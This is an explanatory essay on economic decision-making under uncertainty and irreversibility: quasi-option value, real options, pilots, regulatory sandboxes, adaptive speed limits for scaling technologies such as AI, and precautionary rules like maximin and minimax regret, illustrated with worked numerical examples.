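Economists often assume that people's attitude to a gamble over a given share of their consumption is the same whether they are rich or poor. This assumption is called constant relative risk aversion, and a single number, γ, measures how strong the aversion is. For example, someone offered a coin toss between an income of 100 and one of 400 would swap it for a certain 225 if their γ were 0.5, 200 if it were 1, and 160 if it were 2.

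In this case marginal utility is *v*′ = *c*^(−γ), where *c* is consumption. Differentiating gives

*v*″ = −γ*c*^(−γ−1) and *v*‴ = γ(γ + 1)*c*^(−γ−2),

so that *A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c*. The condition *P* > 2*A* becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1.

The prospect of better science therefore favours early prevention only for people who are not very averse to risk (γ < 1), which may seem surprising. People with a high γ are also prudent, but the wealth effect grows faster than the precautionary effect as γ rises, and the two cancel out at γ = 1.

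Economists' estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, and explaining why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds would require a value of about 30. If γ is above 1, their model without irreversibility supports "learn then act".

#### Adding irreversibility back in

Gollier and colleagues then added the rule that people cannot remove the substance faster than it decays naturally. In their simulations, scientists receive one of two equally likely messages, which move the probability of severe damage up or down from one half. With γ = 0.5, messages that moved it by 0.2 cut the best level of first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the rule, and to less than 2 with it. With γ = 1, learning reduced consumption, but only once the messages were informative enough for the rule to matter. With γ = 2, the two effects opposed each other, and better information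 sometimes lowered consumption and sometimes raised it.

Irreversibility therefore still favours precaution in this model, but when γ is above 1 it has to overcome an effect that favours delay.

#### A reply

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defend the irreversibility effect in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. They argue that Epstein's condition, and therefore the one that Gollier and colleagues built on it, is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may still hold when the condition fails. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gollier and colleagues wanted a rule that would hold for every possible improvement in information, but a regulator deciding about one chemical and one planned study needs to know only what happens in that case.

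Narain and colleagues also dispute that risk aversion causes the effect to fail. In the standard model, γ represents both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike having a good year followed by a bad one. Their simulations separated these two preferences for a household deciding how much to save, where saving more keeps more options open. When the household was fairly willing to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another, the prospect of learning never led it to save less, however risk-averse it was. The effect failed only when the household strongly preferred steady consumption.

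This suggests, as a rough rule, that the irreversibility effect holds when analysts simply add up costs and benefits over the years, as most do for a single product or project, because doing so assumes that people will trade one year's benefits for another's. Gollier and colleagues' result is more troubling for dangers as large as climate change, which could alter the living standards of whole societies.

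### The option to invest

Companies face a similar choice when they consider building a factory. In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared an investment opportunity to a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A company that invests uses up the option, and should count the lost option's value as part of the cost of investing.

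Their best-known example is a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget now sells for 200. Next year the price will either rise to 300 or fall to 100, with both equally likely, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net value of 600, so under the standard rule the company should build. But if it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the opportunity is worth 773 today. The company should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

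Fisher argued in 1997 that Dixit and Pindyck's option value and the quasi-option value were formally equivalent. Other economists later found an error in his proof, and he conceded the point in 2005, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). Traeger (2014) explains the difference. The quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to hold back. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the gain from being able to hold back and learn, minus the gain from acting at once.

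| | Factory | Two-period example |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting now | 600 | 7 |
| Value of postponing and learning | 773 | 9 |
| Value of postponing without learning | 545 | 0 |
| Dixit and Pindyck's option value | 773 − 600 = 173 | 9 − 7 = 2 |
| Quasi-option value | 773 − 545 = 227 (after rounding) | 9 − 0 = 9 |

Both values lead to the same decision if used correctly, but confusing them can lead to the wrong one. An analyst who subtracted Dixit and Pindyck's value of 2 from the 7 that deployment seems to be worth would get 5 and wrongly approve the technology. The subtraction is a mistake because the 2 already includes the comparison with deploying now.

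Companies therefore have reasons to hold back, but only to avoid their own financial losses. In the two-period example, a company that would lose its sales if the technology proved harmful, but would not pay for the damage, has an expected payoff of 19 from deploying now and 9 from holding back. It would deploy at once, even though society would do better if it held back.

### When prevention is irreversible too

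The same logic can work against precaution. Governments and companies often cannot recover what they spend on preventing harm. A power station that installs filters cannot sell them back if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, considered both problems together. People might want to pollute less now in case the damage is permanent, but also to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's in which the pollutant never decays. If all the spending on prevention could be recovered, faster learning meant lower emissions at the start. If some of it could not, faster learning could either raise or lower them.

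Suppose, in a variation on the two-period example, that the technology is already in use and a safeguard costing 8 would prevent the possible loss of 120. The expected loss is 12, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours installing the safeguard now. This gives an expected value over both periods of 19 − 8 = 11, compared with 7 without the safeguard. But the regulator could wait for the news and require the safeguard only if the technology is harmful. The expected cost would then fall to 0.8 and the expected value would rise to 18.2, provided that the safeguard still works when installed late. If late installation fails with probability η, waiting is worth 18.2 − 12η, which is better than acting now as long as η is below 0.6.

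Here quasi-option value supports waiting for evidence. Spending nothing yet is the reversible choice, and a regulator who acts early gives up the chance to save the money.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) works through a more realistic case. A policy would end emissions of 300,000 tonnes of a pollutant a year at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Each tonne in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but after ten years the damage will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Adopting the policy now is worth $0.5 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting ten years, and adopting it only if the damage is high, is worth $87 million more.

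That calculation assumed that 2% of the pollutant decays each year. When Pindyck reduced the rate to 1%, which made the damage harder to reverse, acting immediately became better than waiting by $162 million. The two kinds of irreversibility were so closely balanced that the decay rate alone could determine which choice was better.

In this model, more uncertainty strengthened the case for waiting. When Pindyck changed the two possible levels of damage from $10 and $30 to $0 and $40, keeping the original rate of decay, the advantage of waiting grew from $87 million to $506 million. The government would adopt the policy after bad news in any case, so the advantage of waiting depends on how much it would regret having spent the $2 billion if the news were good. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". This result assumes that the average damage stays the same. If the worst case became worse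 and the best case did not improve, the average damage would rise, which would favour acting sooner.

Saphores and Carr reached a different conclusion in a model where the uncertainty is about the environment itself. When this uncertainty was small, they found no simple irreversibility effect, because the two kinds of irreversibility worked against each other. When it was large enough, the best policy was to cut emissions immediately. So it is not safe to generalise that more uncertainty favours either precaution or waiting, because the effect depends on what people are uncertain about.

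Some evidence also suggests that ordinary people see a disadvantage in committing to prevention too early. The OECD describes a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, which asked people to value having better water now or deciding a year later, when they would know more. They implicitly wanted compensation for giving up that year of learning, equal to more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey had only 158 respondents, so the exact figure is uncertain.

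A regulator can weaken this objection to acting early by choosing measures that are cheap to cancel. Suppose companies could recover half the cost of the safeguard in the example if the technology proved safe, perhaps because they rented the equipment instead of buying it. The expected cost of acting now would fall from 8 to 4.4. Waiting would then be better only if late installation failed less than 30% of the time, instead of less than 60%.

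## How knowledge arrives: with time or through use

In the two-period example, holding back was the best choice because researchers would find out whether the technology was harmful even if nobody used it. Suppose instead that they can find out only if it is used. A society that holds back then knows no more in the second period than in the first. Deployment still has an expected value of −3, so holding back is worth 0. Deploying at once is still worth 7, which makes it the best choice, even though the odds and the possible loss are the same as before.

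Economists who have modelled the regulation of AI recommend very different speeds, and much of the disagreement comes from what they assume about learning.

### Learning that comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman argue for adopting new technologies slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, which they call a disaster. Sectors already using it would then want to switch back, but some could not. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up AI chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

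Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose the chance starts at 20%, and that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Among 100 societies in this position, a disaster is coming in 20, and after 20 years it will have struck about 13 of them. That leaves 7 where it is still to come and 80 where it never will. A society that has seen no disaster by then should put the chance that one is still coming at 7 in 87, or about 8%.

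A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output this year is greater than the expected loss from a disaster this year. If *N* and *O* are what the sector would produce in a year with the new and the old technology, the condition is

*N* − *O* > *p*λη × [*O*/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*N*/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

(This leaves out a factor for how well the new technology suits each sector.) On the right, *p* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Their product is the chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology this year. The square bracket is what a stuck sector would lose from then on: the old technology's output, plus damage of δ times the new technology's output, minus the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate *g* converts this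 growing yearly loss into a present value.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a discount rate of 4%, an old technology that grows by 2% a year and a new one that grows by 2.6%. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 30 years without a disaster, the new technology produces 1.20 for every 1 from the old, so switching gains 0.20 a year. The chance of a disaster has fallen to 5%, and the chance of getting stuck this year is about 0.13%. If the damage is twice a sector's output, the sector would lose 136 if it got stuck. Its expected loss is 0.18, which is less than the gain, so it should switch. If the damage is three times its output, the expected loss is 0.29, so it should stay with the old technology for now.

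Adoption therefore spreads from the least harmful sectors to the most harmful. The formula gives the following path for two growth rates of the new technology.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors using the technology (2.6% growth) | Sectors using the technology (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
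| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Acemoglu and Lensman put full adoption at about 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster one.

### Why a better technology can call for more delay

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society should take longer to adopt a technology that improves faster, for two reasons. First, they assume the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, as it might if better AI produced more convincing disinformation. A yearly loss that starts at 1, grows by 2.6% and is discounted at 4% has a present value of 1/0.014, or 71. If it grows by 3.8%, the present value is 1/0.002, or 500, so the harm from getting stuck with the technology is about seven times as large. Second, most of a fast-growing technology's benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years gives up only a small part of them.

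The paradox depends heavily on the discount rate, because 3.8% is only just below 4%. With a discount rate of 5%, the same formula gives full adoption after about 36 years for the slower technology and 32 for the faster one, which reverses the order. The paradox also depends on how damage changes as the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) considers a case where damage stays fixed. Faster growth then speeds up adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. The abstract of the published version (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) limits the paradox to damage that is large and proportional to productivity.

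The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about the relevant parameter values. They also assume that society is indifferent to risk and that nobody can make the technology safer by changing how people use it. They note that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

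Companies left to themselves would adopt faster than this, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt in the wrong order. AI that fills social media with disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for the platforms. A tax at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption but could not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting sectors with low potential damage use the technology freely and barring the rest until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a supervised trial with a limited number of users.

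The weakest part of the model is its assumption that people learn about a technology's dangers as time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. In the slower-growth case, no sector uses the technology for the first 18 years, yet the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to 9% because no disaster has happened. The absence of harm should not be very reassuring when nobody was using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say that they made learning independent of use mostly for simplicity, and that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is fully rolled out. Such early recognition is plausible for a chemical that toxicologists can test on cells, but less so for harms that arise from how millions of people behave.

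### When only use reveals the harm

The University of Toronto economist Gans (2024) reversed this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, a regulator can discover harm only if people use the technology, and discovery becomes more likely as more people use it.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 50 in each. If the regulator can't learn whether it is harmful, it should allow the technology if the probability of harm, *p*, is below 20%. Now suppose that full use in the first period would reveal the truth, and that the regulator could then withdraw the technology if it proved harmful. Deployment would be worth 10 − 50*p* in the first period and 10(1 − *p*) in the second, and the total is positive if *p* is below one third. At 30%, for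 example, society should accept an expected loss of 5 in the first period because it can expect to gain 7 in the second.

If nobody can withdraw the technology, regulators learn more from a larger first step, but it also leaves more people stuck with any harm, so the best first step is often a partial one. With the same numbers, a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 15% would allow full deployment if there were nothing to learn, but should limit it to about 71% if use is informative. A regulator who puts the chance at 22% would allow none if there were nothing to learn, but should allow about 44% if use is informative.

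Gans compares this with "lab learning", which corresponds to learning by waiting. The table shows how the ability to learn affects first-period deployment. A regulator is optimistic if they would allow the technology without learning more, and pessimistic otherwise.

| How people learn | If they can withdraw the technology | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **By doing** | Deploy more | Deploy less if optimistic, and possibly more if pessimistic |
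| **By waiting** | No change | Deploy less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice is sound for technologies in the bottom right-hand corner, but a regulator who applied it to one in the top left-hand corner would delay its benefits and learn nothing from the delay.

Whether knowledge arrives with time or through use depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well when what is being tested behaves the same way outside, as drugs and building materials mostly do, but less well when people adapt. A short trial of AI in schools might show that pupils lose motivation because their work is harder to assess, but miss the new ways of learning they would develop over several years. A test of a social media algorithm could be wrong in the opposite direction, showing no problem with a program that changes people's behaviour once it is in wide use.

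Learning by doing has another drawback, which the two-period model leaves out. A technology improves as people use it, while the alternatives fall behind. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of nuclear power. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But American submarines used light-water reactors, and private companies then developed the same design for power stations. By the time the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 made safety a pressing concern, light-water reactors were already widespread. A society can therefore learn about a harm through use and find that it has no good substitute ready.

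### Pilots

A pilot lets people learn from use without exposing everyone. In the two-period example, suppose 10% of people use the technology in the first period, and this is enough to reveal whether it is safe. The pilot yields a benefit of 1. If the technology is safe, everyone uses it in the second period, which adds an expected 9. If it is harmful, only the pilot's users are stuck with it, so the expected loss is a tenth of 12, or 1.2. The pilot is worth 1 + 9 − 1.2 = 8.8, compared with 7 for full deployment and 0 for holding back.

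A smaller pilot would be even better if it were equally informative. A pilot covering 1% of people would be worth 8.98, almost as much as the 9 from holding back the technology when researchers can learn about it without anyone using it.

Pilots can be inconclusive, though. Suppose this one shows whether the technology is safe with probability *r* and otherwise reveals nothing. The pilot's users contribute 0.7 whatever happens, a tenth of the value of full deployment. The other 90% of people can use the technology in the second period if the pilot shows it to be safe, which adds an expected 8.1*r*. The total is 0.7 + 8.1*r*, which exceeds the 7 from full deployment only if *r* is above about 0.78.

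This assumes that people can tell when a pilot has failed, but a pilot that finds no harm may have missed it. A pilot that can miss harm is like the imperfect study considered earlier, and it has to detect harm more than five times in six to be better than full deployment.

Pilots are also less useful if people can withdraw the technology in time. If they always could, the pilot would be worth 10, compared with 19 for full deployment. The pilot is the better choice only if withdrawal fails more than five times in six, the same threshold as for holding back in the original example.

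#### How large a pilot should be

A larger pilot is more likely to be informative but exposes more people. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out the best pilot size for an AI system that seems too risky to release in full but that a regulator could later withdraw. They assume that a pilot with *m* users produces information with probability (*m*/κ)^*a*, where κ is the smallest number of users certain to produce it and *a* is below 1, so the first users add the most to the probability. If *a* is one half, a pilot with a quarter of the necessary users has an even chance of being informative.

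In a population of *n*, the best size is

*m* = κ(*a*Λ*n*/κ)^(1/(1 − *a*)), up to a maximum of κ.

Here Λ is the expected future gain per person from the information, weighted by how much people care about the future, divided by the expected net harm today from each additional user, weighted by how much people care about the present. When *a* is one half, doubling Λ makes the best pilot four times as large.

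A developer's Λ is higher than society's because developers don't bear most of the harm to others and, Guerreiro and colleagues assume, are more optimistic. Developers therefore run pilots that are too large, and later release some systems they should withdraw.

The best policy in the model has two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the developer to a pilot of the right size. After seeing the results, the regulator approves the system or orders its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer choosing such a pilot for itself.

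In this model, a pilot of some size is always worthwhile for a risky system, because the first few users are informative and setting up a pilot costs nothing. If pilots had a fixed cost, it would be best to neither test nor release some systems. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, similarly finds that a company deciding whether to adopt AI should prefer a pilot to holding back only if what it learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

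Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a case in which only the first period matters. The regulator then allows any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbids the rest, with no pilots. Ruling out pilots goes too far if the irreversibility applies only to copies already released. The pilot in the two-period example could not be withdrawn either, but it was worth 8.8 because the decision about everyone else was still open.

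#### Why not just make developers pay?

Economists often prefer to charge companies for the harm they cause. In his paper on the direction of innovation, Gans finds that holding companies liable after harm occurs often works better than restricting them early, because they then take possible harm into account while still being free to innovate. But everyone in his model starts with the same estimate of how likely the harm is.

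Guerreiro and colleagues agree that liability works under that condition, but not when developers are more optimistic than the regulator. An optimistic developer expects to owe little in damages and releases the system anyway. A tax set in advance could correct for the optimism, but the regulator would have to know what the developer believed, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A limit on the number of users does not require this knowledge. Liability is also a weak deterrent if the damage could exceed what a company can pay.

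These conclusions depend on how economists set up the problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing produced the best outcome, and recommended combining mandatory testing with liability.

Regulators already use something like the two-stage policy. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced regulatory sandboxes in 2015 so that companies could test new financial products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. American and German authorities run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

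### Harms that pilots cannot reveal

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm to society is proportional to the number of users, and that short-run outcomes are a noisy but unbiased guide to long-run outcomes. Many of the harms that worry people don't fit these assumptions.

A pilot can miss rare harms. If a product seriously injures one user in 100,000, a pilot with 10,000 users has a 90% chance of producing no such injuries. A short pilot, like Renn's small steps, would also miss harms that take years to appear.

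Harms that depend on scale are the hardest to detect. A trading program may be harmless when a few investors use it, but cause a crash when most of the market uses it and every copy sells at once. A pilot on 1% of the market would probably show no sign of this danger, and might even make the program look good. For such harms, *r* is close to zero below some level of use, and that level may be unknown.

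If a regulator expands use in small steps after the pilot, harms that arise only with wide use may appear while part of the population is still unexposed. But each step brings use closer to the level at which such harms start, so the regulator has to decide how fast to expand.

### Limiting the speed of scaling

Companies usually know more about their technology than regulators do. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for rules that work reasonably well whatever a company has learned privately. Its solution resembles a regulatory sandbox. The company pays a fixed fee, experiments freely up to a quota, and then has to stop.

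The quota protects society against "weak optimism". Suppose a technology might cause a rare but enormous disaster. Each step without one makes the company more confident. The company would bear only part of the damage, so it needs less confidence to continue than society would want. Under an ordinary tax on each additional step, it could continue long after a regulator with the same information would have stopped. If the regulator is also learning, the quota should rise or fall with the regulator's beliefs.

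*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds the passage of time, so people learn both by doing and by waiting. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down later. Scaling up is informative but commits society further. Pausing can also be informative, because some side effects take time to appear, but it delays the benefits. The two kinds of learning can interact, since a later discovery may change how people interpret what they saw at a smaller scale.

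The regulator's best rule is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company may scale up the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information, and changes the cap as it learns more. The company may go slower without penalty.

#### Why the cap works when companies know more

The first of the paper's two main theorems is that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee. This holds for any company that gains more from success, or loses less from failure, than society does, whatever extra information the company has.

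If the company knows no more than the regulator, society gets what the regulator could have achieved by running the technology itself, and no rule can guarantee more. If the company knows more, it can use that knowledge only to go slower. Given the same evidence, such a company would be at least as willing as society to take risks, so when it chooses to slow down, society has reason to want that too.

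In the two-period example, the cap in the first period is the fully revealing 10% pilot, which is worth 8.8 to society if the company has no private information. Suppose instead that the company has secretly found out whether the technology is harmful, and would have to pay for more than a twelfth of any damage. It will then not run even the pilot if the technology is harmful, which raises the expected value to society to 9.9. If the company would pay for none of the damage, it will run the pilot whatever it has found out, and the expected value stays at 8.8.

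The drawback of this guarantee is that the cap limits deployment to 10% in the first period even if the company knows that the technology is safe. A regulator who could trust the company completely would allow full deployment if the technology is safe and none if it is harmful, a policy worth 18. The speed limit gives up most of that gain because the regulator cannot tell an informed company from a merely optimistic one.

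#### Why the regulator would keep to it

A regulator may be tempted to change a rule that looked good at the start, and companies that expect this will plan for the change. The second theorem is that, if the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both gives the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

Other rules can give the same initial guarantee by combining the same caps with payments. If one of these rules rewarded the company for scaling all the way up to the cap, the regulator would later do better to cancel the reward, because a company with bad news would then be freer to stop early. The speed limit has no payments to cancel, which matters because governments cannot easily bind their successors.

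Slowing down can also give people time to make a technology safer, for example by developing vaccines or passing new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology may become safe over time, and if it is less likely to do so at larger scales. The regulator then has another reason to set a lower cap.

#### What a speed limit needs

The guarantee protects society against what the regulator does not know about the company, but not against the regulator's mistakes. The cap is based on the estimate of the chance of harm that the regulator and the company both start with, so if that estimate is much too low, the cap will be too loose. The regulator also has to be able to measure how far a company has scaled up, and to stop it. For AI, scale could mean the number of users, the computing power used in training or the number of tasks a system performs without supervision,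 and a company could stay within a limit on one of these while increasing another. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

The cap in their model applies to a single company under a single regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues also study one country, and note that cooperation between countries is essential when harms cross borders. Rivals can make waiting more or less worthwhile. If another country deploys the technology first and all the harm stays there, other countries can learn from its experience while they wait, so holding back is worth 9 again. But every country would then prefer someone else to run the trial, so there may be too few trials or none. If the harm spreads across borders, a cautious country could suffer the damage without the benefits, and its own limits would not slow companies abroad.

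## Choosing when no probabilities can be given

Every calculation so far has started from a probability of harm, but there may be no defensible estimate for a new technology. Suppose experts put the chance of harm anywhere from 1% to 50%, with no good reason to trust one figure over another.

In the original two-period example, deploying now is worth 20 − 130*p* and holding back is worth 10 − 10*p*. *Regret* is how much less a choice yields than the best choice would have yielded.

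| Chance of harm | Deploy now | Hold back | Regret from deploying | Regret from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.7 | 9.9 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | −45 | 5 | 50 | 0 |

If the experts' whole range lay on one side of the breakeven point of about 8%, their disagreement would not affect the decision. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) calls this check breakeven analysis in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. For example, a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of $150 million to $5 billion is worth adopting, even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall. But the experts' range of 1% to 50% includes 8%, so the regulator needs some other rule.

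### Four rules

The simplest rule is to make a best guess and carry on as before, but the range has more than one natural middle. Halfway between 1% and 50% is 25.5%, which favours holding back. Measured in ratios, the middle is about 7%, since 7 is seven times 1 and 50 is about seven times 7. That favours deploying now, which is worth 10.9 at 7%, compared with 9.3 for holding back. The principle of insufficient reason (treating all possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about them) doesn't settle which middle to use, and Sunstein considers the principle essentially arbitrary.

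Best guesses may also be biased. The economist John Quiggin (2004), in *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, argues that planners who work from a single central projection tend to be too optimistic, because bad surprises are usually larger than good ones. The range of 1% to 50% shows how this can happen. If the chance of harm is as likely to lie between 1% and 2% as between 10% and 20%, and so on up the scale, its median is 7% but its average is 12.5%. The expected loss depends on the average, so the regulator should hold back, although a regulator using the median would deploy. Quiggin also argues that every formal model leaves something out, and that these omissions make the least understood options look better than they are. He cites the long record of investment projects that returned less than their planners had forecast. This record is decent evidence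 about projects, whose promoters want them approved, but a model of a new technology could also leave out benefits that nobody has thought of.

*Maximin* means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst case is −45 for deploying and 5 for holding back, so the regulator holds back. In this example, maximin amounts to assuming that the most pessimistic expert is right, even if all the others put the probability of harm at one in a million.

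*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 50 for deploying and 8.8 for holding back, so the regulator again holds back. With only these two options, the rule gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range. If the range were 1% to 12%, a regulator using minimax regret would deploy, while one using maximin would still hold back. Minimax regret can also lead to a compromise if the regulator can let only some people use the technology. Allowing 15% of people to use it cuts the largest regret to about 7.5, whereas maximin would allow nobody to use it.

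The fourth rule is to work out the expected value under each expert's estimate, weight the results by how far one trusts each expert, and add them up. With two experts, one estimating 1% and the other 50%, holding back is better if the pessimist gets more than 15% of the weight. People who cannot agree on a probability might still agree on whether the pessimist deserves that much weight. The weights are a kind of probability, though, so anyone who thinks probabilities are meaningless here will object to them too.

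Some people would give bad outcomes extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons. One is ambiguity aversion, where people who cannot assign sharp probabilities decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, where people give worse outcomes more attention even when the odds are known. The difference affects how long a restriction should last. A regulator who is cautious only because of ambiguity should relax the restriction as research narrows the range of probabilities, even if the centre of the range stays the same.

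Sometimes we can list the possible outcomes but can't give even a range of probabilities for them. The worst case is −110 for deploying and 0 for both holding back and a permanent ban. Maximin compares only worst cases, so it ranks holding back and a ban equally, although holding back is clearly better because it yields 10 if the technology is safe. Minimax regret ranks holding back above a ban, because if the technology is safe, the regret is 10 from holding back and 20 from a ban.

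### When maximin and minimax regret disagree

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a case devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and officials could add iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists hold three different opinions about what would happen.

| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
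|---|---|---|---|
| **Add iron acetate** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The officials do nothing under maximin, because the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. They treat the lake under minimax regret, because their greatest possible regret is then 5 rather than 7. Hansson thinks that doing nothing is the precautionary choice, since precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it also counts the benefits that people give up. The philosopher Daniel Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

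Under minimax regret, unlike maximin, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options is best. Suppose someone proposes draining and restocking the lake, which would be worth −9 if the lake is doomed and −20 otherwise. Nobody would choose this under either rule. But it raises the largest regret from adding iron acetate from 5 to 8, so under minimax regret the officials should now do nothing. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding such options to the list.

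### Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is implausible as a general rule. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated maximin with a choice between two gambles. The first ends with either $100 or being shot, and the second with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, the second is better, which seems right if the odds are unknown. But as Sunstein notes, the first might be better if the chance of being shot were one in ten million.

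In 2006 Gardiner therefore proposed using maximin only under four conditions, three of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable information about the probabilities.
- The people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

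Gardiner argued that climate change meets these conditions. Stabilising emissions would cost a lot in absolute terms, but he thought the world economy could manage it, and the damage from not stabilising them might be catastrophic.

The usual objection is that the conditions make the decision too easy. Steel observes that many rules that otherwise conflict would all recommend precaution under these conditions, so they don't help us decide what to do when precaution requires large sacrifices. Sunstein doubts that the second condition holds even for climate change, because rapid cuts in emissions could raise energy prices and increase poverty. In the two-period example, holding back loses 10 if the technology is safe, and most real disputes are about whether that loss should matter to people.

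Gardiner's supporters can loosen the second condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred interprets it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, so the gains don't have to be trivial. But this comes close to assuming the conclusion, since critics deny that a possible catastrophe always outweighs a likely benefit. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects instead that a handful of practices from navigation fit people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does.

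Many economists reject maximin because it seems to require infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under true uncertainty, since nobody can be accused of ignoring odds that don't exist. Milton Friedman would have answered that odds always exist, because people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about strangers and mysterious noises, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

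He concedes, however, that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say, for example, that a risk is between 1% and 5%. The economists' objection then regains some of its force, because someone who applies maximin despite knowing such a range would accept almost any sacrifice to remove a danger whose highest possible probability is tiny.

### Irreversible and catastrophic harm

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm. Under the first, regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. This is the reasoning behind quasi-option value, so it works only if people will learn something in time. Under the second, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case, which can apply even when there is nothing to learn.

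He has since tried to say how far these precautions should go. In *Maximin* (2020) he calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but attractive under certain conditions. In 2024 he reduced the decision to two questions, how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much people lose by ruling it out. Regulators can often answer both without probabilities. If a new technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst, maximin would require a ban, which is absurd if a loss of $10 million is bearable. In the two-period example, holding back gives up 10 in the best case and avoids a loss of 110 in the worst, so precaution looks sensible.

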